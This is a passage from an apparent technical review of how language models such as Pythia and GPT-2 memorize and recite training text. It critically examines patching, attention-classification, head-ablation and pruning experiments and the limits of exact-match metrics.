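Counting correct tokens also doesn't show how much the treatment model had to learn about the tokens the control model got wrong. Suppose the control model gives the right token a probability of 40% and a wrong one 45%. The right token counts as unpredicted, although a small change in the probabilities would correct the prediction. A name that the control model gives a probability of 0.001% counts the same. Measured as $-\log_2 p$, the information missing from the prediction is about 1.3 bits in the first case and 16.6 bits in the second. The remaining 75% of the tokens are therefore a mixture of tokens that needed only a small correction and tokens that the control model rated very unlikely.

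Even a passage made mostly of predictable tokens can depend on memory, because one wrong token ends an exact recitation. Ordinary prediction gets many of the tokens right but rarely the whole passage. When Liu and colleagues retrained models on the most strictly filtered training data, the models completed only about 1% of the deleted sequences.

Looser filtering gives much higher figures. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment with a 1.5B OLMo 2 model, which completed 74.4% of the test sequences although it had never seen them word for word. Near-copies left in the training data probably explain much of this, as they did for Liu and colleagues. Scores on several tests in *Hubble* (2025), a set of models released for research on memorization, also mix memorization with generalization. Separating the two may require methods that trace a prediction back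 to particular training examples.

If recall relies on ordinary prediction, models that predict better should reproduce more after the same training. Huang and colleagues found this when they inserted passages at different stages of Pythia's training. Later checkpoints reproduced longer stretches than earlier ones, and the 2.8B model reproduced more after 20 exposures than the 160M model did after 40. However, later checkpoints also reproduced more of the shuffled passages, which are hard to predict. Better models must therefore also be better at storing arbitrary strings. The researchers suggest this may be because the models have already trained on web addresses, identifiers and the digits of π.

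### Exchanging states between the two models

A recited token that the control model can't predict may still depend partly on mechanisms that both models share. To measure this, Huang and colleagues ran both models on the same prefix and copied internal values from the treatment model into the control model, one layer at a time and at every prefix position. They then counted how often the control model produced the memorized token, leaving out the 25% of tokens that it already predicted without the copied values.

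For the feed-forward part of a layer, there were three versions of the test:

- In the baseline, the control model receives the treatment model's residual stream from the layer below and its attention output. The feed-forward part still works from the control model's own input. The success rate is $p_{\text{none}}$.
- In the input version, the feed-forward part also receives the treatment model's input, but processes it with the control model's weights. The success rate is $p_{\text{in}}$.
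- In the output version, the researchers copy the treatment model's feed-forward output as well, so the control model receives the complete result of that layer. The success rate is $p_{\text{out}}$.

The ratio $R$ is the share of the layer's effect that the control model's weights can reproduce:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{none}}}$$

Suppose the control model produces the memorized token in 10% of cases at baseline, 34% with the treatment model's input and 50% with its output. Then $R = 24/40 = 0.6$. The control model's weights produce 60% of the increase that the treatment model's weights produce, even though they weren't trained on the passage. The test for attention swaps the roles of the two parts.

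Copying the final layer's vectors made the control model produce the next memorized token in 85% of cases. This is mainly a check that the two models' vectors are compatible, since the final vector almost determines the output. In most layers, $R$ was above 50% for both attention and feed-forward parts. It was around 30% for the components in layers 1, 3 and 4 that probably store some of the new information. Huang and colleagues point out that even 30% makes it hard to isolate the memorized information, because the unchanged weights also help produce the memorized tokens.

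A high ratio is weaker evidence of shared machinery than it may seem, because the treatment model's input to a layer already contains whatever the changed layers below have added. If layer 1 of the treatment model has retrieved a clue to the next word, layer 7 of the control model may be able to process that clue even if the control model could not have found it. The two models also started from the same checkpoint and trained separately for only a short time, so most of their weights should be similar anyway. The experiment shows that a passage learned late in training can reuse much of an existing network. A passage learned early may be different, since the model's general abilities were still forming. Eichin and colleagues report that much of Pythia 1B's memorization happened before or while its score on a grammar test first levelled off, around step 10,000.

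The exchange could induce one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four. Huang and colleagues take this as further evidence that the information is distributed across tokens, as their trigger patching suggested. Another possible explanation is that the copied vectors cover only the prefix. Once the control model has written a token, it processes that token with its own weights, which have never learned the passage. If recall uses the changed weights for each new token, the control model should soon stop reproducing the passage, even if the prefix vectors contain a lot of information about it. Copying the vectors at the new positions too would show whether the failure comes from the prefix vectors or the missing weights.

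### Passages that seem to need only one exposure

Ordinary prediction could also explain why models appear to memorize passages they have seen only once. Huang and colleagues drew a million sequences from the deduplicated Pile and found that Pythia 6.9B could reproduce at least 32 tokens from about 9,000 of them. They then searched a sample of the training data to estimate how often 2,500 of these sequences occurred. About 94% occurred at least once per 5 million training examples, or roughly 20 times in the whole corpus.

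The researchers read through the remaining 6% and sorted them into four types.

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Template whose variable parts are usually in the prompt | 54% | Computer code that returns and sets a variable named in the prompt |
| Variant in spacing, punctuation or wording | 21% | A numbered Bible verse about treading on "the lion and adder" |
| Repeating or counting pattern | 17% | Rows of steadily increasing numbers |
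| Composition of common patterns | 8% | Combinations of HIV drugs followed by their abbreviations |

For the variants, a search for exact copies missed most of the model's exposure to the text. The other three types, which make up 79% of the total, are largely predictable from the prompt. The researchers also looked at checkpoints saved before the model trained on the passage. In the examples they print, the earlier model could already produce the passage or a close variant. This is strong evidence against the model learning the whole passage from one exposure. But a close variant would not count as an exact match, so that exposure may still have taught the model the last few details.

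The researchers then measured the effect of one exposure directly by putting a passage into the first batch of 200 additional training steps and testing the model every ten steps. The longest recitation came 25 to 100 steps after the exposure, probably because the optimizer's running averages kept applying the passage's gradient. It was shorter with larger batches, where one passage has less influence on the update. The peak of about 12 tokens for Pythia 6.9B, mentioned earlier, came from the largest batch size tested, 128.

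Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024, which should weaken the effect further. The test also made memorization easier by using about twice the original learning rate, and by shortening the training examples from 2,048 tokens to 224, so that the passage competed with less other text. Some of the 12 tokens may not be remembered, because the researchers recorded the longest match over many prompts, and a model that had never seen the passage would probably predict an easy stretch of it correctly too. Pythia models of up to 6.9B parameters are therefore very unlikely to learn an arbitrary passage from one exposure, but the experiment doesn't show what much larger models can do.

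Batch size seems to have a different effect on passages that a model sees many times. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compared 1B-parameter models trained with the same amount of computation. Larger batches increased verbatim recall, most of all for sequences that appeared more than 32 times. Large batches may weaken the effect of a single exposure without preventing a model from memorizing frequent text.

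### Sorting passages by their attention patterns

Dentan and colleagues classify whole passages instead of single tokens. Their "Guess" class contains extractable sequences whose prefix largely determines the continuation. It includes all the reconstructed sequences, along with others whose prefix and continuation share enough wording for the prefix to constrain about half or more of the continuation's tokens. All other extractable sequences are classed as "Recall".

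These labels are based on the text alone, without a control model to check what is predictable. A passage ending in "Thank you very much" could be labeled Recall because the phrase doesn't repeat the prefix, even though it is easy to complete. A passage that does repeat its prefix may contain a detail the model has to remember. The classes are therefore only a rough guide to how much a model must remember to reproduce a passage.

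Dentan and colleagues examined attention weights in Pythia 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B to test whether the classes correspond to differences inside a model. For a 64-token sequence, each attention head produces a 64-by-64 grid of weights showing how much each position attends to every earlier one. The researchers combined the heads in each layer into one grid and gave the stack of grids to an image-recognition network. Such a network can detect a pattern wherever it occurs, which helps because moving a phrase within a text also moves its attention pattern.

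If a classification scheme corresponds to real differences in attention, the network should be able to learn it. The researchers compared 54 schemes. They used equal numbers of examples from each class and kept training brief so that only conspicuous differences would count. They scored each scheme by the F1 score of its worst class, which is high only if the network finds most members of that class and seldom assigns other sequences to it. The last column below uses their correction for the number of classes, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

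| Scheme | Lowest F1 | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Recited, recollected, reconstructed, not memorized | 64.7 | 53 |
| Best scheme with four classes | 72.8 | 64 |
| Reconstructed, all other extractable, not memorized | 87.7 | 82 |
| Guess, Recall, not memorized | 89.0 | 84 |

The last two rows are nearly equal, so most of the improvement over the older scheme comes from merging recited and recollected sequences. The broader definition of guessing adds little, and the narrower one scores slightly higher on the average over all classes, as opposed to the worst class (90.7 against 89.9). Attention patterns clearly distinguish text that repeats or continues a visible pattern from other extractable text, but they don't show that the model recalls the other text without ordinary prediction.

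### Lower layers or upper layers?

Dentan and colleagues next asked which attention weights the image networks used to recognize each class. They calculated how strongly each weight could raise the correct class's score, kept only positive influences, and subtracted the average for the other classes. They then removed negative values, rescaled, and multiplied the result by the attention weight, so that a connection counted only if the model used it. They took the strongest value across the heads of each layer and averaged over many sequences.

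In Pythia 12B, described as having 36 layers, the evidence for Guess peaked at layer 6, where it formed diagonal lines in the part of the grid that represents attention to the prefix. A diagonal line appears when successive tokens attend to successive earlier ones, as happens when a text repeats a phrase. The evidence for Recall peaked in the final layer, just below the main diagonal, where each token attends to the few tokens before it. For text that wasn't memorized, the middle layers mattered most.

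Dentan and colleagues infer from this that the low-layer attention head found by Stoehr and colleagues, which attends mainly to rare tokens, mostly helps with guessable text. As support, they report that 54% of the samples in the GPT-Neo dataset were code, whose strict syntax makes continuations easier to predict. This is plausible for some of the samples, but being code is a poor proxy for being guessable. In their own benchmark, separating code from other extractable text gave a lowest F1 of 75.6, compared with 89.0 for separating Guess from Recall. A licence notice in a code file can be as hard to guess as one on a web page. Repeating the gradient analysis on the GPT-Neo passages that aren't code would be more informative.

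Eichin and colleagues came close to running this test in Pythia models. They filtered out text with repeated phrases, typical code characters, heavy capitalization or more than five digits, so most of what remained resembled natural English prose. In this filtered text, they found that memorized sequences were most sensitive to changes in the lower layers. The lower layers therefore can't matter only for code and repetitive text, at least in models up to 6.9B parameters. Some of the remaining sequences may still have been easy to predict in other ways, since the filter used only surface features.

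Both sets of results can be right because the two studies measured different things. Eichin and colleagues measured how changes to weights affect the loss on a passage, which helps locate the weights where training stores it. Dentan and colleagues measured which earlier positions the model reads from, and left out the feed-forward layers. A feed-forward layer near the bottom could store part of a sentence and add information about the next word to the residual stream. An attention head near the top could then combine this information with the last few words. In that case, the first method would identify layers near the bottom of the network and the second would identify layers near the top, even for the same passage.

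The subtraction step adds to the difference because it removes any attention pattern that the classes share. The maps therefore show what distinguishes recalled text from guessed and unmemorized text. Lower-layer attention that helps with every kind of text would disappear from the Recall map, even if recall required it.

Researchers have interpreted the short-range attention in the upper layers as the model filling in gaps between remembered tokens. If so, even passages in the Recall class are partly produced by ordinary prediction. They also argue that this gap-filling differs from the model's general abilities, because unmemorized text relied more on the middle layers. This second claim is less certain, because the unmemorized sequences are ones the model fails to continue correctly. Unseen text that it predicts with high confidence might show the same short-range pattern.

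### Do rarely seen passages form a class of their own?

Prashanth and colleagues treat recollected sequences, which have five or fewer exact copies, as a separate class because different features predict whether a Pythia model memorizes them. More copies made memorization more likely among rare sequences but had little effect among frequent ones. Rare sequences were also more likely to be extractable if they contained no rare tokens. As Pythia 12B trained, the recollected share of extractable sequences grew while the recited share shrank, so repeated exposure to the most frequent passages can't explain all of the increase in memorization.

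To test their classes, they predicted memorization with a separate statistical model for each one. This was more accurate overall than using a single model for all sequences. It also beat a three-way split chosen by automatic search, except on the rare sequences, where it produced many false positives. The classes are useful for prediction, but this doesn't mean that recall works differently in each, because a model can memorize two passages for different reasons and still reproduce them through the same mechanism.

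The boundary at five copies may also be partly a product of the method. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* reports that the probability of memorization rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of repetitions, which suggests a gradual increase. Prashanth and colleagues also used perplexity in their predictions, and perplexity falls as a model sees a passage more often. Perplexity could therefore account for much of the effect of extra copies, so that the number of copies adds little to the predictions.

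Dentan and colleagues reject a separate class for recollected sequences and call few-shot memorization, meaning memorization from a handful of exposures, possibly "illusory". In their test of the older scheme, recollected sequences had the lowest F1, 64.7, because the networks often confused them with the other classes. But random guessing among four classes of equal size would score about 25, so the networks could often identify recollected sequences. The result shows that the classes overlap but still differ. The networks also could not have detected any difference in the feed-forward layers.

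The variants that Huang and colleagues found support the idea that models recall many passages because of near-copies in the training data. This seems to conflict with Prashanth and colleagues' finding that, among rare sequences, having more close textual matches in the corpus made no difference to memorization or made it less likely. However, they selected these matches by comparing the prompts, and similar prompts can have different continuations. For example, two sections of a law may open with the same words and then diverge, which would make each harder to recite. The finding therefore doesn't rule out that near-copies help when their continuations also match.

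Much of the disagreement disappears if how a model learns a passage and how it recalls it are treated as separate questions. Eichin and colleagues found that, during training, other text kept overwriting recited passages but left recollected ones mostly intact. Dentan and colleagues compared attention in finished models. A rare passage could have an unusual training history, and the model could still reproduce it using much the same attention patterns as for a frequent one. To test this, researchers could plant some passages often and others rarely, with no near-copies of either, and train the model until it reproduces both equally well. They could then compare attention and feed-forward activity during recall, without the differences in topic and wording that complicate comparisons of text from the Pile.

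## Does recall stop when attention heads are removed?

The attention patterns that Dentan and colleagues found in finished models may accompany recall without being necessary for it. Removing attention heads tests more directly whether recall depends on them. In small Pythia models, removing a single head ends nearly all recall. In larger models, researchers have stopped most of it by removing hundreds of heads or by switching off attention in a quarter of the layers. These results show that recall needs attention, but they are weaker evidence that particular heads are specialized for it, because an exact recitation fails at the first wrong token, and mild damage to a model's predictions can therefore look like the loss of a passage.

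### One head in the first layer

Eichin and colleagues looked for an important head because what Pythia learned from different recited passages overlapped, mostly in the attention parts of the lower layers. Their method scored only whole attention layers, so they took the three with the most overlap and zeroed the parameters of each head in turn. Most heads had little effect when zeroed, but without head 0 of layer 0 the model reproduced only 5 of 32 recited sequences and 1 of 32 recollected ones. These counts probably come from Pythia 1B, the study's main model. The researchers report that removing one head has this effect in Pythia models of up to 1B parameters.

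Removing this one head raised the loss on control text by about 0.25, which is a 28% increase in perplexity ($e^{0.25} \approx 1.28$). *Pruning as a Defense* (Gupta, Waghela and colleagues, 2025) reports perplexities of 7.42 for Pythia 12B and 9.32 for Pythia 2.8B, a difference of 26%. Removing the head therefore worsens ordinary prediction about as much as replacing the 12B model with the 2.8B one. Zeroing about 16,000 selected weights also ended recall, and it worsened prediction of the control text less.

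The head may do something more general than recall. Eichin and colleagues report that it emerges in the first 10,000 steps of training, and compare it to other simple ways of using context, such as copying, that models learn early. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026; not the Huang who led the planting experiments) reports that in GPT-2 small (124M), four of the five heads that mattered most for copying a word from earlier in the prompt were in the first two layers. If the Pythia head helps the model use its prompt in many ways, recitation would also need it.

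Stoehr and colleagues singled out attention head L1H2 in GPT-Neo 125M by its gradients and its attention to rare tokens, but they never switched it off, so nobody has shown that the model needs this head to recite. When they fine-tuned the model, they changed the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, wherever in the network these were, not a single head. Eichin and colleagues say their own result echoes this work, but they misreport it as showing that fine-tuning a single attention head was enough to remove memorized text.

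### Why a missing head may not matter

In Pythia models with 1.4B or more parameters, the same search found no single head whose removal ended recall. The overlap between memorized sequences also moved to higher attention layers. Eichin and colleagues suggest that larger models have a more refined mechanism with several copies. If so, removing one copy would leave the others in place. But the search covered only three attention layers in each model, so it could have missed a critical head in another layer.

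*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes a general problem with removing heads one at a time. If two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, so the search can't detect that they matter, even though removing both has a large effect.

Removing an important head can also have little effect even when no other head exactly duplicates it, because later parts of the network adjust. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer was removed, another partly compensated. It also found that late feed-forward layers normally lower the score of the leading token, so they could compensate by lowering it less.

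*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how much other components compensate when a single head is removed. It tested several models, including Pythia 1B on a million tokens of the Pile. If a head directly adds 2 points to the correct token's score, but removing it lowers that score by only 1.2, other components have made up the remaining 0.8. Many heads in the later layers showed this self-repair, though it was incomplete. A small drop in recall after removing a late head may therefore understate what the head normally contributes. This makes the first-layer head in the smaller Pythia models more striking, because the eleven or more layers after it don't make up for its loss.

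### Removing hundreds of heads

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed many heads at once and chose them without using any memorized text. They gave each head an on/off switch, froze all the model's weights, and trained only the switches. With the settings they used, the training objective amounts to

$$\max(0,\ \Delta) + \lambda \sum_{h} s_h$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much the switches raise the loss on ordinary text, so the first term penalizes any increase. Each head $h$ has a trainable number $s_h$ between 0 and 1, and is on if this number is above 0.5. The second term adds a small penalty, set by $\lambda$, for keeping heads on. Training starts with every head on and turns off those the model doesn't need for ordinary text.

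The ordinary text was either WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, or LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The table gives the results for WikiText. A sequence counts as reproduced if the model, given 32 tokens, generates the next 32 exactly. The random rows are averages over five random choices of the same number of heads.

| Model and heads removed | Sequences reproduced | WikiText perplexity |
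|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B), none of 1,200 | 5,540 | 10.08 |
| GPT-2 XL, 729 redundant | 473 | 9.16 |
| GPT-2 XL, 729 random | 330 | 146.82 |
| Pythia 2.8B, none of 1,024 | 20,000 | 7.56 |
| Pythia 2.8B, 396 redundant | 2,875 | 7.32 |
| Pythia 2.8B, 396 random | 4,326 | 18.30 |
| Pythia 6.9B, none of 1,024 | 20,000 | 6.90 |
| Pythia 6.9B, 374 redundant | 3,500 | 6.73 |
| Pythia 6.9B, 374 random | 4,751 | 17.20 |

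Removing the redundant heads cut recall by 83% to 91% and slightly improved perplexity on WikiText. The switches trained on LAMBADA turned off fewer heads, and different ones, and recall fell less. Pythia 2.8B, for example, lost 249 heads and still reproduced 6,995 sequences, while its accuracy on LAMBADA rose from 74.9% to 75.4%. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that memorization is spread across the attention heads rather than confined to a few critical ones.

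Removing random heads reduced recall about as much as removing the redundant ones, so the size of the reduction depends mostly on how many heads are removed. The choice of heads matters much more for ordinary prediction than for recall. Removing random heads more than doubled the perplexity of both Pythia models, and a model that predicts badly will fail to recite whether or not the missing heads were involved in memory. Removing the redundant heads is a more informative test because the models recited just as little but still predicted Wikipedia text well.

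One of the GPT-2 XL results for removing randomly chosen heads is probably an error. With 729 heads removed, the model reproduced an average of 140, 330 and 910 sequences for prompts and continuations of 16, 32 and 50 tokens, respectively. The LAMBADA results list the same three numbers for the removal of 558 heads. Three averages over different random choices would almost never all match, so at least one set of counts can't be trusted. The Pythia results don't have this problem.

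The Pythia baselines look doubtful in a different way. For both models and at all three lengths, the count is exactly 20,000, the number of sequences drawn from a published list. When Eichin and colleagues re-ran sequences from that list, 10% to 20% were not recalled even with no heads removed. This could explain some of the apparent loss, but not most of it.

A larger uncertainty is whether the heads that are redundant for Wikipedia articles are also redundant for code and similar material, which make up most of what Pythia memorizes. Each pruned model's language performance is reported only on the benchmark used to select its heads. Heads that track brackets, indentation or the fields of a data record might contribute little to predicting Wikipedia text, and removing them would make the model worse at predicting all code, memorized or not. Measuring perplexity on unmemorized code would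 show how much of the lost recall comes from this general decline.

### Sharper attention and a wider lead

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also counted how often a head put more than 95% of its attention weight on a single position, in memorized text and in other text. This happened more often on memorized text, by a factor of 1.40 in Pythia 2.8B and 1.76 in GPT-2 XL. Different heads also focused on the same position more often on memorized text. The researchers suggest that many heads together make the model much more likely to produce the memorized token, and that removing some of them weakens this effect.

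The difference in sharpness shrank after pruning, to ratios of 1.22 and 1.32. The remaining heads also spread their attention more widely than before, on both memorized and other text. Since the switches were trained without regard to sharpness, the researchers suspect that removing some heads alters the input to later ones, which then attend less sharply. Because pruning also changes the heads that remain, it is hard to attribute the lost recall to the removed heads alone.

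The clearest change was in the gap between the scores of the model's first and second choices.

| | Memorized text | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B, intact | 8.79 | 2.01 |
| Pythia 2.8B, pruned | 3.60 | 1.86 |
| GPT-2 XL, intact | 7.68 | 2.02 |
| GPT-2 XL, pruned | 3.86 | 1.76 |

A gap of 8.79 makes the first choice about 6,600 times as likely as the second, and a gap of 3.60 makes it 37 times as likely. Pruning barely changed the gap on other text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro see this as a sign that pruning selectively affects the mechanism behind memorized text.

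But they averaged the gap over all the tokens the model generated, and a pruned model usually stops reproducing the memorized passage at some point and continues with ordinary text, which has ordinary gaps. If a quarter of the tokens kept the original gap of 8.79 and the rest had the ordinary 1.86, the average would be 3.6 even if the gap on the passage itself had not shrunk. The smaller gap could therefore be a result of failed recall as well as a cause. Feeding the model the correct training text and measuring the gap at each token would distinguish these possibilities. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro describe their evidence on the mechanism as correlational and list a comparison with equally predictable unmemorized text as future work.

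### Switching off attention in the upper layers

In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) replaced an entire layer's attention weights with the identity matrix, so each position attended only to itself. They did this in GPT-Neo 1.3B and 2.7B and in Pythia models from 1.4B to 12B. The layer still added something to the residual stream but could no longer bring in information from earlier tokens.

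Researchers switched off attention in one layer at a time. In the last quarter of the network, this reduced recall and barely lowered scores on standard benchmarks. In the early layers, it made the model collapse. Larger models were less affected. When the researchers switched off attention in a whole quarter of the layers, exact match fell to nearly zero whichever quarter they chose, but switching off the last quarter did the least damage to other abilities.

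Recall failed whichever quarter of the layers had its attention removed, so the test doesn't support the common interpretation that recall depends on the upper layers in particular. The last quarter differed in that removing its attention had little effect on benchmark scores. Reciting 32 or 50 tokens exactly is also a stricter test than a benchmark on which a model needs only to prefer the right answer, so the same loss of precision could ruin recall and leave benchmark scores almost unchanged.

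Dentan and colleagues offer a more specific explanation based on their classifiers, which suggested that recalled passages depend on short-range attention in the last layers. If they do, switching off that attention would break recitation but leave most ordinary predictions intact. Dentan and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is indirect, and propose repeating the layer experiments separately for guessed and recalled passages to test whether the lower layers matter more for guessed passages and the upper layers for recalled ones.

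Gupta and colleagues tried a cruder intervention on Pythia models with 160M to 12B parameters, deleting the weights closest to zero. In the 12B model, they removed 35% or 45% of the weights in the chosen layers. The unpruned model reproduced about 2.2% of 5,000 training sequences. Pruning only the attention layers lowered this to 0.8%, the largest reduction of any method they tried, but raised perplexity from 7.42 to 10.79. Pruning both attention and feed-forward layers lowered recall to 1.4% and raised perplexity to 8.20. Pruning attention alone therefore reduced recall more, but also made the model much worse at predicting text in general.

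They also compared pruning the first and last quarters of the network. In Pythia 12B, pruning the last quarter left 1.0% of sequences recalled and a perplexity of 8.33, while pruning the first left 1.2% recalled and a perplexity of 8.79. The difference in recall is too small to rely on, because the unpruned model's score varied by 0.2 percentage points between two sets of runs. The lower perplexity after pruning the late layers fits the results of Menta and colleagues better than any claim about where recall happens.

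### One wrong token in 32

Nearly all these experiments count exact recitations, which can exaggerate mild damage, as with the deletion of individual weights. A model that still gets each token right 93% of the time, with independent errors, gets 32 in a row right only about 10% of the time:

$$0.93^{32} \approx 0.098$$

The exact-match count would be the same if a tenth of the passages were fully intact and the rest had vanished, even though that difference matters a lot for finding where passages are stored.

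The counts for GPT-2 XL suggest that the truth lies in between. With 729 heads removed and fewer than half remaining, the model still reproduced 5.6% of its memorized sequences when the prompt and continuation were each 16 tokens long, 8.5% at 32 tokens, and 23% at 50. If errors were independent and equally likely at every token, longer continuations would fail more often. For independent errors to produce these figures, accuracy per token would have to rise from 84% to 93% and then 97%. Longer prompts may give the pruned model more clues, or the passages that pass the 50-token test may already be more firmly memorized.

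The same arithmetic applies to the first-layer head in Pythia. With this head removed, the model still recalled 6 of 64 sequences (9%), and its loss on control text rose by 0.25. Suppose its loss on memorized text rose by the same amount because 7% of the tokens went from near certainty to a probability of 3% ($0.07 \times 3.5 \approx 0.25$). The model would then still recall about 10% of the sequences. General damage of the size seen on control text could therefore explain the result, if it were concentrated on a few tokens.

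Removing random heads from Pythia 2.8B, however, raised the loss on WikiText by about 0.88, much more than removing the single head raised it on control text, yet the model still recalled 22% of the memorized sequences. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differ, but it suggests that the single head matters more to recall than its effect on other text would predict.

A score less strict than exact match would help settle this. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes that an added space or a missing comma is enough to fail an exact-match test, and instead counts a passage as extracted if the output is within a chosen distance of the original. By that standard, the newsletter form that GPT-Neo 125M reproduced with one phrase wrong would count as extracted. For ablation studies, the average log-probability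 of the correct tokens would be even better, since it shows damage too small to change the output.

### Controls for removing a head

Huang's audit shows how easily a head-removal experiment can go wrong. In GPT-2 small, each layer's 12 heads produce separate outputs $z_h$, which an output matrix then combines:

$$a = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_h z_h$$

Removing head $h$ means setting $z_h$ to zero before this step. A program that Huang examined instead set a head-sized slice of the combined vector $a$ to zero, which removes a little of every head's contribution. When the task was to copy a repeated word, the two methods ranked the 144 heads almost independently (a correlation of 0.057), and their top fives had no head in common. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro's switches act on each head's output, and Eichin and colleagues zeroed the head's own parameters, so neither method, as described, makes this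 mistake.

The audit also shows why accuracy is a poor measure of an ablation's effect. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying problems right and none of a set of addition problems. Accuracy can't fall below zero, and near 100% it can barely change even when the model becomes much less confident. Memorization studies start at 100% by design, since they select passages that the model recites perfectly, and successful ablations end near zero.

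Huang chose the five best heads using half of the copying problems and tested them on the other half, to check that they had not scored well by chance. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average. The average drop was 0.029 for randomly chosen heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers, and none of 1,000 random draws produced a drop as large as the chosen five did.

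Eichin and colleagues made a rough comparison within layers by also removing neighbouring heads, which had little effect. But they used the same 64 sequences to choose the layers and to test the heads. The effect they report is too large to be explained by chance in choosing among a few dozen heads, though it may be smaller on other memorized passages.

Showing that a head is specific to one task proved harder. Huang compared the damage to copying with the damage to addition. Removing the chosen heads hurt copying more, but the difference from random heads was not statistically significant ($p = 0.078$), and it became weaker in a larger repetition ($p = 0.274$). In the smaller DistilGPT2, the difference was significant ($p = 0.001$). So a head can have a large and repeatable effect on a task without being specific to it. No one has yet tested a supposed memorization head in the equivalent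 way, by comparing the damage to recited passages with the damage to unseen text that the model predicts just as confidently.

Both the audit and the single-head experiment in Pythia set values to zero, which can put the model in abnormal internal states. Kadem and Zheng describe an alternative, replacing a head's output with its average over many texts, which would remove only what the head contributes to a particular passage. If the smaller Pythia models still recalled passages after that replacement, they would have needed the head's usual contribution and not anything it read from the passage.

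A head could pass all these tests without storing any text. Removing heads leaves the feed-forward weights unchanged, and Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro say their method should not count as unlearning because sampling or longer prompts might still recover the passages. In the one-layer networks of Nguyen and colleagues, the attention layer mainly helped to identify the sequence. They froze attention at different points in training and then trained only the feed-forward layers on new random sequences. These layers learned better when the attention output distinguished the sequences more clearly. Removing such heads could therefore stop a model from reciting a passage because the attention output no longer identifies it, even if the weights that store the words are intact.
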